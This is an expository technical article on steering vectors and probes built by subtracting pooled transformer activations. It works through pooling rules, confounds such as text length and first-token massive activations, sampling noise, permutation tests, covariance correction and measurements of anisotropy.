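# Do differences of pooled transformer activations encode meaningful semantic directions?

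## Hidden states, pooling and subtraction

A large language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, before it predicts the next word. Researchers often use these vectors to study what a model represents about a text, such as its topic or tone, and subtraction is one of their most common tools. To find an "anger direction", for example, they run the model on angry texts and on texts without anger, average the vectors within each group, and subtract one average from the other. They then use the result to detect anger in new text or to make the model write more angrily. The calculation takes a few lines of code and always produces a vector, but that vector may not be related to anger. Whether it is depends on which vectors and texts the researchers average, and on what they count as being related to anger.

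### One vector per token per layer

The models at issue are decoder-only transformers, the kind of neural network behind GPT-3 and most chatbots since. Such a model first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In the description by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the embedding begins a running sum, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks take the current sum as input and add their output to it. So the vector for token $t$ after layer $\ell$ is

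$$h_t^{(\ell)} = e_t + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_t^{(k)} + m_t^{(k)}\right),$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding and $a_t^{(k)}$ and $m_t^{(k)}$ are the outputs of layer $k$'s attention and feed-forward blocks at that position. This vector is the token's hidden state, also known as its activation. It has 1,600 coordinates in GPT-2-XL, an older model, and several thousand in the open models that most recent experiments use. A 400-token passage in a 32-layer model gives 12,800 hidden states.

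Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text. For the same reason, two texts that start with the same tokens have identical hidden states before the first token that differs.

### Pooling

Work on concepts usually needs one vector per text, so researchers pick a layer and collapse its token vectors into one. This step is pooling. The two standard rules, for a text $x$ with $n$ tokens, are mean pooling and last-token pooling:

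$$\phi_{\text{mean}}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}h_t, \qquad \phi_{\text{last}}(x)=h_n.$$

A toy model whose hidden states have two coordinates might give the three-token text "She was furious" the hidden states (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 5). Mean pooling gives (2, 2), and last-token pooling gives (3, 5). If the last word changes to "calm", the first two hidden states stay the same because they come before the change, and the third might become (3, −1). The mean is then (2, 0) and the last-token vector is (3, −1). Subtracting calm from furious gives (0, 2) under mean pooling and (0, 6) under last-token pooling. Both differences point in the same direction, but the mean-pooled one is a third as long because averaging divides the change in the last hidden state by three. In a 400-token passage, mean pooling would divide the same change by 400.

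To compare vectors researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and ignores length. In the toy example, the two differences have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. The two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.71 under mean pooling and 0.22 under last-token pooling, so how similar they appear depends a good deal on the pooling rule. Both numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, because the hidden states of unrelated texts also tend to point in similar directions (anisotropy).

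According to *NV-Embed* (2024), which presents a model for turning texts into vectors, a mean over tokens can dilute the few phrases that carry the information, while the last token may depend too heavily on the text just before it. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) lists nineteen pooling rules, including the maximum over tokens, the mean of the last four, eight or sixteen tokens, and averages over only certain parts of speech.

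### Two subtractions that share a name

"The difference between pooled activations" can refer to two quite different quantities. One is the difference between two single texts, $\phi(x)-\phi(y)$, as in the furious and calm example. It contains everything that sets those two texts apart in the model, and in real text that is a lot more than mood. The other is the difference in means, between two sets of texts:

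$$v=\frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x\in D_+}\phi(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x\in D_-}\phi(x),$$

where the texts in $D_+$ have the property and those in $D_-$ do not. Here the hope is that the peculiarities of single texts wash out and the property remains.

Two well-known methods for changing a model's behaviour sit on either side of this line, and neither of them averages over the tokens of a text. Activation Addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced, uses a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The method pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and subtracts the hidden states at a chosen layer position by position:

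$$h_A^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)}(p_+) - h^{(\ell)}(p_-), \qquad h^{(\ell)}(p^*) \leftarrow h^{(\ell)}(p^*) + c\,h_A^{(\ell)}.$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the two prompts, $p^*$ is the user's prompt and $c$ sets the strength. The difference $h_A^{(\ell)}$ is a short sequence of vectors, one per token position. The method adds each vector to the matching position in the user's prompt and uses no pooling at any step.

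Contrastive Activation Addition uses many pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (other papers often cite the first author as Rimsky), start from two-option questions. One asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with yes and no as options A and B. Each question $q$ yields a contrast pair, two texts meant to differ only in the property under study. Both contain the whole question. One ends with the letter $r_+$ of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter $r_-$ of the opposite answer. The method records the hidden state at that letter and averages the differences:

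$$v=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,\,r_+,\,r_-)\in D}\left[h^{(\ell)}(q,r_+)-h^{(\ell)}(q,r_-)\right].$$

Each text contributes one hidden state, taken at its final letter, and the method averages over questions rather than tokens. In the terms used above, this is last-token pooling followed by a difference in means, since with matched pairs the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. The method then adds $v$, times a chosen multiplier, at every position after the user's prompt.

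Other work does average over tokens, but in different ways. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for methods of detecting and changing concepts, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) average over all tokens from all positive texts at once. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) average within each text first, then over texts. If one angry text has 10 tokens and another has 90, the first method gives the longer text 90% of the weight, while the second gives it half.

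Venhoff and colleagues study behaviours such as backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They have no natural set of opposites to subtract, so they subtract the average of the whole dataset. If the same pooling applies throughout, this gives a shorter vector in the same direction as the ordinary difference in means. If a share $s$ of the dataset has the property, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages with and without it, the overall average is $s\mu_+ + (1-s)\mu_-$. Subtracting this from $\mu_+$ leaves $(1-s)(\mu_+-\mu_-)$.

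Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the difference in means is the best single vector to add to every negative hidden state if the goal is to minimise the mean squared distance between each state and its positive partner. This follows from the textbook fact that a mean minimises squared error. The result holds whatever the pairs contain, so it would also hold for pairs that differed in length but not in anger.

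### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that subtraction can recover a concept rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent high-level concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. It goes back to word-vector analogies, in which "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three readings: that pairs of words or texts differing only in the concept all differ along one line, that a linear function of the hidden state can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. They connect the three mathematically, but only for the final layer, and most experiments use earlier layers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*,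 separate a strong version of the hypothesis, on which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. They object that nothing could refute the weak version, because anyone can answer a counterexample by saying that the feature is not one of the "some". They propose making the claim about one feature at a time, for a specific model, layer and dataset, which is the only form of the claim that someone with a single difference vector needs.

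Even if the hypothesis holds, angles between hidden states must be interpreted carefully. Park and colleagues point out that applying any invertible linear map to the final hidden states, and a compensating map to the vectors for output words, leaves every predicted probability unchanged but can change cosine similarities. The training objective therefore gives no reason to treat the ordinary cosine as the right measure of similarity in meaning.

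### Three standards of success

A difference vector can succeed at separation, at meaning or at control, and evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for another.

Separation is the easiest to test. The vector is used as a probe, a simple classifier on hidden states. It gives each text the score $v\cdot\phi(x)$, and texts with the property should score higher. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random positive text scores above a random negative one, which is 0.5 by chance. If the positive texts score 3 and 5 and the negative texts score 1 and 4, the positive text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The test texts have to be held out, meaning not used to compute the vector, because with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred texts, some direction will separate almost any two groups by accident.

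A direction can score well on held-out texts and still be mislabeled. Suppose all the angry texts came from a complaints forum and all the calm ones from an encyclopedia. A direction for "forum post" would also separate new texts from those two sources. Source is then a confound, a property other than the intended one that also differs between the two sets. Park and colleagues give the example of a probe for French, which could pick up information about gender if French text were disproportionately about men.

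So evidence for meaning has to come from new kinds of text that break such links. Some tests keep the concept and change everything else (angry letters, angry fiction, angry texts of another length), and the score should stay high. Others, like some of the negatives in Wu and colleagues, keep the surface but remove the concept by using a related word in an unrelated sense. For anger, a text might describe somebody who is mad about jazz. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds that if hidden states represent a property, they must be able to misrepresent it. So when the score is wrong about a text, it is useful to check whether the model goes on to treat the text as the score would predict. If it does, the direction probably represents the concept for the model and not just for the researcher.

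Testing whether a direction controls a model's output requires an intervention. Steering adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h+\alpha v$, to see how the output changes. If the vector is meant to make text angrier, a person, a trained classifier or another language model can judge whether it did. It is harder to show that the effect is specific, because any large enough push will alter the output somehow. One baseline is a random direction of equal strength. Wu and colleagues have a language model rate each steered answer for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, then take the harmonic mean, so a fluent, angry answer that ignores the question scores low. Agarwal divides the rise in a neighbouring concept by the rise in the target. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measure how much each vector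 disturbs the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences, and compare vectors only at equal disturbance. They acknowledge that equal disturbance on neutral text does not guarantee equal disturbance on the task itself.

Sadeghi and Becker explain why the best vector for detecting a concept can differ from the best vector for steering it. Suppose angry and calm texts differ on average by 1 on each of two uncorrelated coordinates, but within each group the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 100. A good detector should give the second coordinate very little weight, because the difference between the groups is small relative to the noise there. The standard formula for the best linear separator, $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$ with $\Sigma$ the covariance within the groups, gives (1, 0.01). But the difference between the group means is (1, 1), so shifting the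 calm texts' hidden states to match the angry texts' average means moving them equally along both coordinates.

Steering also leaves open whether a model normally uses a direction, because the model may respond to a push along a direction that plays little part in its ordinary work. Harding's criterion of use requires the model to draw on the information when it performs its task. To test this, researchers remove the information from the hidden states, leave the rest as nearly intact as possible, and check whether the model gets worse at tasks that depend on that information.

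## What subtracting two averages cancels and what it keeps

Subtracting one average from another removes what the two share and keeps everything else. To see what this means for hidden states, it helps to split each state into parts. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, do this using only averages. They run a model on many texts of the same length $T$ and write the hidden state at position $t$ of text $c$ as

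$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the global mean, the average over all texts and positions. The position vector $\text{pos}_t$ is the average over all texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$. The context vector $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over all positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The residual is what remains, such as the effect of a particular word at a particular place. Any table of numbers can be split this way, as in two-way analysis of variance, so the formula alone doesn't show that the parts are meaningful. But Song and Zhong also found that context vectors cluster by document and topic. In GPT-2, their average cosine similarity is 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters.

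Most experiments use texts of different lengths. The position vectors can then come from a reference corpus, and the context vector and residual can be lumped together as $s_t(x)$, the part specific to text $x$. For two texts with $n_x$ and $n_y$ tokens, mean pooling gives

$$\phi(x)-\phi(y) = \big[\bar p(n_x)-\bar p(n_y)\big] + \big[\bar s(x)-\bar s(y)\big], \qquad \bar p(n)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\text{pos}_t.$$

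The global mean always cancels. The position vectors cancel if the two texts have the same length, but generally not otherwise. By construction, they sum to zero over all $T$ positions, but a shorter text averages only the first few.

How much a mismatch in length matters depends on the model. By Song and Zhong's measure of relative size, position vectors are 0.84 times the size of the centred hidden states in GPT-2 on web text, but only 0.07 to 0.21 times in Llama 2, depending on the corpus. In GPT-2 they are also nearly perpendicular to the context vectors, with an average cosine of 0.05, so a mismatch in length mostly adds something unrelated to topic. In Llama 2 the average cosine is 0.19 to 0.32, so a mismatch in length can look a little like a difference in topic. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied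 a similar split to versions of a small Llama model, including one with no built-in position encoding. After the first layer, the first four or so tokens already had position vectors quite unlike those of later tokens. Four tokens make up 40% of a 10-token text but only 1% of a 400-token text.

### A first token that outweighs the concept

Suppose the first token of every text carries an extra 1,000 in coordinate 1, and the concept adds 2 to coordinate 2 of every token. (Real models often do have an enormous value at the first token, a massive activation.) A 10-token text with the concept has the mean (100, 2), and a 20-token text without it has the mean (50, 0). Then

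$$(100,2)-(50,0)=(50,2), \qquad \cos = \frac{2}{\sqrt{50^2+2^2}}\approx 0.04,$$

where the cosine is with the concept axis, (0, 1). The vector is almost entirely about length. It would be useless as a detector, because the concept raises a text's score by 4, while cutting a text from 11 tokens to 10 raises it by about 455. If both texts had the same length, or if the researcher left out the first token before averaging, the difference would be (0, 2) and the cosine would be 1. Last-token pooling also avoids this particular problem, but it leaves $\text{pos}_{n_x}-\text{pos}_{n_y}$ in the difference instead.

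Averaging over thousands of texts does not cancel the first token's contribution if the texts with the concept tend to be shorter. Matching the average length may not cancel it either. The first token adds $1000/n$ to the mean of a text with $n$ tokens, so it cancels only if the two sets have the same average of $1/n$. If half the texts with the concept have 10 tokens and half have 30, while all the texts without it have 20, the average lengths are equal. But the first token adds 66.7 to the average for texts with the concept and 50 to the average for texts without it. The difference between the averages is (16.7, 2), and its cosine with the concept axis is 0.12.

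Averaging over all tokens at once, as Wu and colleagues do, would fix this case, because first tokens would make up one token in 20 on both sides. But it has its own bias. If text $i$ has $n_i$ tokens and pooled vector $\phi_i$, then

$$\frac{\sum_i n_i\phi_i}{\sum_i n_i} = \bar\phi + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n,\phi)}{\bar n},$$

so the average over tokens differs from the average over texts by a term for whatever goes with length. If the longest angry texts are mostly legal complaints, the average over tokens contains more of the legal style.

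### Properties that go with the label

Length is only one of the things that can differ between two sets of texts. Suppose each property $k$ shifts a text's pooled vector along its own direction $u_k$, in proportion to the amount $z_k$ of that property in the text. Then the difference in means is

$$v = \Delta_1 u_1 + \sum_{k\ge 2}\Delta_k u_k, \qquad \Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[z_k\mid +]-\mathbb{E}[z_k\mid -].$$

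The term $\Delta_1 u_1$ is the shift the researcher wants, and the sum contains every other shift that is associated with the label. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, because the estimated effect of one property includes the effects of correlated properties left out of the analysis. For example, suppose 80% of the angry texts and 20% of the calm texts are customer complaints. If anger shifts the pooled vector by 1 and being a complaint shifts it by 3 in a perpendicular direction, the difference is (1, 1.8), and its cosine with the anger direction is 0.49. Collecting more texts from the same sources would only make the estimate of (1, 1.8) more precise.

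Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a bias of this kind in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from the AXBENCH benchmark, sorted the instructions into five topic clusters, and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from one cluster. They computed a vector for each concept by averaging its mean-pooled hidden states and subtracting the average of all the class averages. With the skewed data, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 (on a scale from 0 to 2). When they removed the topic direction from the vector, the score rose to 0.583. This is good evidence that the topic component caused the drop, although a skew this large is easier to notice than most real ones.

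The omitted property can also be the model's own answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers vectors built from a model's successes and failures at judging whether one sentence follows from another. If the failures mostly fall in one answer class, the difference between successes and failures is close to the difference between "entailment" and "contradiction". A vector meant to improve reasoning then mainly pushes the model towards one answer. Replacing the difference in means with the first principal component (the direction of greatest variance) had the same result, so the problem came more from the data than from the subtraction.

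Contrast pairs set many of the $\Delta_k$ to zero, because both texts in a pair share a topic, a source and most of their wording. But they do not remove differences that come with the property. If a writer turns a calm letter into an angry one, the new letter will probably have shorter sentences and more exclamation marks. Whether these are part of anger or confounds depends on what the researcher means by anger. The sum above also assumes that shifts add up. If a model represents anger in fiction differently from anger in complaints, the difference in means is an average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs in the dataset.

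### The choice of comparison set

Researchers usually name a vector after the positive texts, but the vector depends just as much on the negative ones. Suppose coordinate 1 stands for pleasantness and coordinate 2 for emotional intensity. Texts about love average (1, 1), texts about hate average (−1, 1), and ordinary texts average (0, 0). "Love minus hate" is (2, 0) and "love minus ordinary" is (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71 between them. Love and hate are both intense, so intensity cancels in the first difference but stays in the second. Either vector could reasonably be called a love direction, so the name is of little use without the comparison set.

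*Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023) demonstrates this on a small scale in GPT-2-XL. ojorgensen averaged hidden states from a middle layer over ChatGPT-written stories in three genres (fantasy, science fiction and sport), then listed the words that the model's output layer associates most strongly with each average. Before any subtraction, "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive" are among the top words for all three, presumably because the global mean dominates each average. After subtracting the average of general text, the fantasy vector gives "Elven", "warrior" and "jewel", but the sports vector gives "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding", which sound more like storytelling than sport. Subtracting the average of stories in many genres instead gives "applause", "scoreboard" and "Wembley" for sport. ojorgensen calls this evidence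 anecdotal, but it fits the algebra. If the average for sports stories is the sum of a sport component, a story component and the global mean, then subtracting general text removes only the global mean, while subtracting other stories also removes the story component.

### Sampling noise

Even with perfectly matched sources, two finite sets of texts will differ by chance. Suppose one coordinate of a token's hidden state has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two tokens from the same text have correlation $\rho$ in that coordinate. For $N$ texts of $n$ tokens in each set, the difference in means has variance

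$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right].$$

Longer texts shrink only the second term in the brackets. If $\rho$ is 0.1, a 400-token text is equivalent to about 10 independent tokens, so 50 such texts contain 20,000 tokens but are equivalent to only about 490 independent ones. Adding more texts would therefore help much more than using longer ones.

Adding up all coordinates gives the expected squared length of the measured difference $\hat v$:

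$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat v\|^2 = \|v\|^2+\frac{2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{N},$$

where $v$ is the true difference, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the pooled vectors within each set, and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of their variances. Take 4,096 coordinates with variance 1 each and a true difference of length 10. With 50 texts per set, the noise term is 164 and the signal term is 100, so the measured vector typically has a cosine of about 0.62 with the true one. With 500 texts per set, the cosine is about 0.93. The formula also implies that measured differences get shorter as samples grow. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports this pattern, with raw differences shrinking as the researchers added examples while steering improved.

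The noise term remains even when there is no true difference. Suppose a researcher split one set of calm texts into two random halves, subtracted the averages and scaled the result to length 1. The result would look like any other direction. With 50 texts per half and the same 4,096 coordinates, it would separate the two halves by about 13 standard deviations, but it would do no better than chance on new texts.

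A permutation test checks for this. The researcher shuffles the labels, rebuilds the vector from scratch and recomputes some statistic $T$, such as the vector's raw length or its AUROC on held-out texts. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{T_{\text{shuffled}}\ge T_{\text{observed}}\}}{1+B}.$$

It is important to rebuild the vector after each shuffle, because otherwise the test doesn't account for the vector having been fitted to the original labels. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) looks for a direction running from small-scale to large-scale social roles, using 75 roles at five levels and 20,000 shuffles. It found strong evidence that the levels fall in order when it shuffled labels along a fixed axis, but weaker evidence when it rebuilt the axis for each shuffle. The shuffle should also move whole texts, or whole topics if several texts share one, because tokens from the same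 text are not independent.

Cosines between vectors need a similar baseline. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out that two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. This spread is too narrow a baseline for hidden states, which do not vary equally in all directions. It would make a cosine of 0.3 overwhelming evidence of a relationship. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, built a vector for reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen3-14B from last-token contrast pairs. Its cosines with random directions had a standard deviation of 0.014. When they randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, as in a permutation test for matched pairs, the resulting vectors' cosines with the original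 had a standard deviation of 0.577, and a quarter of them were above 0.5.

They show that this spread is roughly

$$A=\frac{\operatorname{rms}_i(d_i\cdot u)}{\operatorname{rms}_i\|d_i\|},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, $u$ is the unit vector along the average difference, and rms is the root mean square. If single pairs already differ mostly along one line, any signed average of them will also lie close to that line. The number of pairs does not appear in $A$, so adding pairs does not narrow the spread. The raw length of a sign-flipped average does shrink as pairs accumulate, so length is a better statistic for this test than cosine.

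Another way to measure noise is split-half agreement, the cosine between vectors built from two separate halves of the data. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) measured this for pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba, keeping each topic within one half. With last-token pooling, agreement across four models was 0.74 to 0.87 for English but only 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Even where agreement was 0.10, a trained classifier still told pleased from annoyed 62.5% of the time, so hidden states can contain a property even when the difference in means doesn't give a consistent direction for it.

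Even a vector with high agreement may encode message length rather than sentiment. With mean pooling, one model's Yoruba vector had an agreement of 0.943 at an early layer, but its cosine with a direction separating long messages from short ones was 0.997 in absolute value. A permutation test doesn't rule this out. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with length as well as with sentiment, so a vector that encodes only length can pass.

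### Correcting for covariance

The difference in means doesn't account for how much texts vary within each set. Correcting for this variation gives $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, the best linear separator described earlier, which statisticians call linear discriminant analysis (Fisher, 1936). The two versions are the same up to scale if the variance within each class is equal in every direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses both, under the name mass-mean probes, to detect whether a statement is true. It applies the corrected version to held-out statements from the same dataset and the plain version to other datasets, where the covariance may differ.

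Marks and Tegmark argue that the difference in means estimates the direction along which a model represents truth better than logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe. If another feature varies independently of truth, along a direction not perpendicular to the truth direction, the direction found by logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from that feature. The difference in means does not tilt, because the feature averages out. The feature averages out only if it is independent of the label, which is the condition $\Delta_k=0$ again.

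They tested the argument by adding vectors to LLaMA-2's hidden states at the end of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference in means computed from statements about cities scored 0.77 and a logistic regression vector scored 0.13, although the two classified statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

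As a control, Marks and Tegmark also built a difference in means from nonfactual text, subtracting the average activation for texts with an unlikely last word from the average for texts with a likely one. This vector scored 0.70 in the smaller model, though as a truth detector it did worse than chance on some datasets. They suggest it worked because likelihood and truth correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish test. Likelihood could therefore account for some of the original effect, but probably not all of it, because adding negated statements about cities, where the likelier statements tend to be false, raised the city vector's score from 0.77 to 0.85.

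The covariance correction can reduce the effect of a confound, but it makes a perfect confound worse. In the example with the large first token, if lengths vary a lot within both sets, coordinate 1 is noisy and the correction shrinks its weight. But if every text with the concept has 10 tokens and every text without it has 20, coordinate 1 does not vary within either set, and the correction puts practically all the weight on length.

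There is a practical problem as well, because with fewer texts than coordinates the covariance matrix has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker get around this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-).$$

A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly, and a very large one gives back the plain difference. Sadeghi and Becker measured detection and steering across this range of $\lambda$ in three models, for truthfulness and sentiment, using last-token hidden states. Detection was best with $\lambda$ near the average variance per coordinate, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. Steering was strongest with $\lambda$ 10 to 316 times that variance, where the direction is much closer to the plain difference. Sadeghi and Becker connect this to the brain-imaging result that multiplying the ideal detector by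 the covariance of all the hidden states gives back the difference in means. The detector is a filter that suppresses noise, while the difference in means is the pattern by which the two classes differ.

Estimating a covariance also takes more data than estimating a difference in means. *MidSteer* (2026) found that results in Llama-2-7B settled at about 5,000 prompts for its covariance estimate. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses 250 contrast pairs per difference in means in the chat version of the same model, a number chosen after convergence tests.

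### Belrose's worst-case argument

Im and Li's proof that the difference in means is optimal concerns the distance between hidden states, not how the model uses them. Nora Belrose addresses that use in an argument that the research group EleutherAI published in 2023. Belrose supposes that a researcher has labels for a concept, but that the model uses a somewhat different concept, which it computes from a hidden state $x$ with a linear function $\eta(x)=\beta\cdot x+\alpha$. The researcher does not know $\beta$. The only other assumption is that $\eta$ predicts the researcher's labels at least slightly better than a constant guess.

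It follows that $\beta\cdot\delta>0$, where $\delta$ is the difference in means. If $\beta\cdot\delta$ were zero or negative, positive texts would on average score no higher than negative ones. For any standard (convex) measure of error, replacing each class's scores with their average cannot increase the expected error. Moving both averages to a common value cannot increase it either, because the positive average was not above the negative one. This gives a constant guess that does at least as well as $\eta$, which contradicts the assumption.

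So adding $\delta$ raises $\eta$ for every $\beta$ that satisfies the assumption. No other direction has this property, because if $u$ has any component perpendicular to $\delta$, some allowed $\beta$ makes $u\cdot\beta$ negative. In the earlier example of two coordinates with unequal noise, the difference in means is (1, 1) and the best detector is (1, 0.01). If $\beta=(-2,3)$, adding (1, 1) raises $\eta$ by 1, but adding (1, 0.01) lowers it by 1.97. This would explain why a direction that detects a concept well can work badly for steering.

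The "worst-case optimal" guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, not its size, since $\beta\cdot\delta$ can be positive but arbitrarily close to zero. The guarantee also applies to confounds. If the angry texts are shorter, a linear readout of length predicts the labels better than a constant does, so adding $\delta$ moves that readout too. In the first-token example, adding (50, 2) raises the concept, but it raises coordinate 1 by 25 times as much.

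The worst case also includes every possible $\beta$, even the many that no trained model would use, so another direction can still do better in practice. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found intermediate directions on their path that steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference in means while disturbing neutral text equally. When they computed the directions from the same short prompts they steered, the gain fell to 31% in one model and disappeared in the other two. For truthfulness, no direction clearly beat the difference in means in the main experiment.

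The linear readout is a simplification, because the layers after the edit are not linear. The argument is therefore most plausible for small edits. The proof also uses the exact difference in means. An estimate from 50 texts per set, with a cosine of 0.62 to the true difference, has a large perpendicular component, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

Pooling adds another gap because later layers process the hidden states of individual tokens, not a pooled average. The proof still applies if $x$ is the hidden state of a token drawn at random from all the texts and the same readout works at every position. But $\delta$ is then the difference between averages over all tokens, which equals the difference between averages of the pooled vectors only when text length is unrelated to those vectors within each set.

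## Measurements of anisotropy, rogue dimensions and massive activations

A shared offset can inflate cosines, and a few extreme coordinates can distort differences. How much they do so depends on their size in real models, which researchers have been measuring since 2019.

### The average cosine of random tokens

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, examined three language models of the time: ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The measure of anisotropy was the average cosine similarity over $m$ random pairs of words, each in its own context:

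$$\hat A=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos(x_j,y_j).$$

If vectors pointed equally often in every direction (isotropy), $\hat A$ would be close to 0. Ethayarajh found no isotropic layer in any of the three models, and in GPT-2's last layer the vectors of almost any two words had a cosine similarity close to 1. Two uses of the same word were still more alike than two different words, but less so in the upper layers. Ethayarajh took this as a sign that upper layers produce more context-specific representations.

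A shared offset is enough to produce high cosines. Suppose each hidden state is the global mean $\mu$ plus a part specific to the token, and that this part averages zero and has typical length $\sigma$. Two random hidden states then have an average cosine of roughly

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{1+r^2},\qquad r=\frac{\sigma}{\|\mu\|}.$$

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measures something close to $r$. It averages the hidden states of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens over web text, then takes the ratio of the spread of these averages to the distance of their centre from the origin. In GPT-2, this distance grows from 2.4 at the embeddings to 379 after the last layer. The ratio is about 0.8 through most of the network and 0.30 at the end, which by the formula would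 give average cosines of about 0.61 and 0.92. In Google's newer Gemma 2, the distance grows from 25 to 424, and the ratio falls from 3.07 to between 0.61 and 0.75 in the later layers, which would give an average cosine of around 0.7. Single hidden states vary more than averages do, so their cosines should be somewhat lower.

Some recent models have even higher average cosines. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, ran 21 models on the same sentences in ten languages. At the layer where each model's languages overlapped most, random hidden states had average cosines between 0.86 and 0.99. In Qwen3-8B, a cosine of 0.99 between two texts would therefore be no evidence that they have anything in common.

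### One to three coordinates account for most of the cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked whether anisotropy belongs to the whole space or to a few coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so it splits exactly:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}c_i(u,v),\qquad c_i(u,v)=\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

For example, (10, 1, 2) and (10, 2, −1) have a cosine of 0.95. The first coordinate contributes all of it, because the contributions of the other two, 0.02 and −0.02, cancel. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each $c_i$ over 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia, in four models with 768 coordinates each, and divided by the average cosine to get each coordinate's share. If all coordinates contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%.

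| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Share of largest coordinate | Share of largest three | Variation in cosine explained without those three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0.64 | 27.5% | 80.9% | 35% |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.89 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 23% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.51 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 5% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 30% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 15% |

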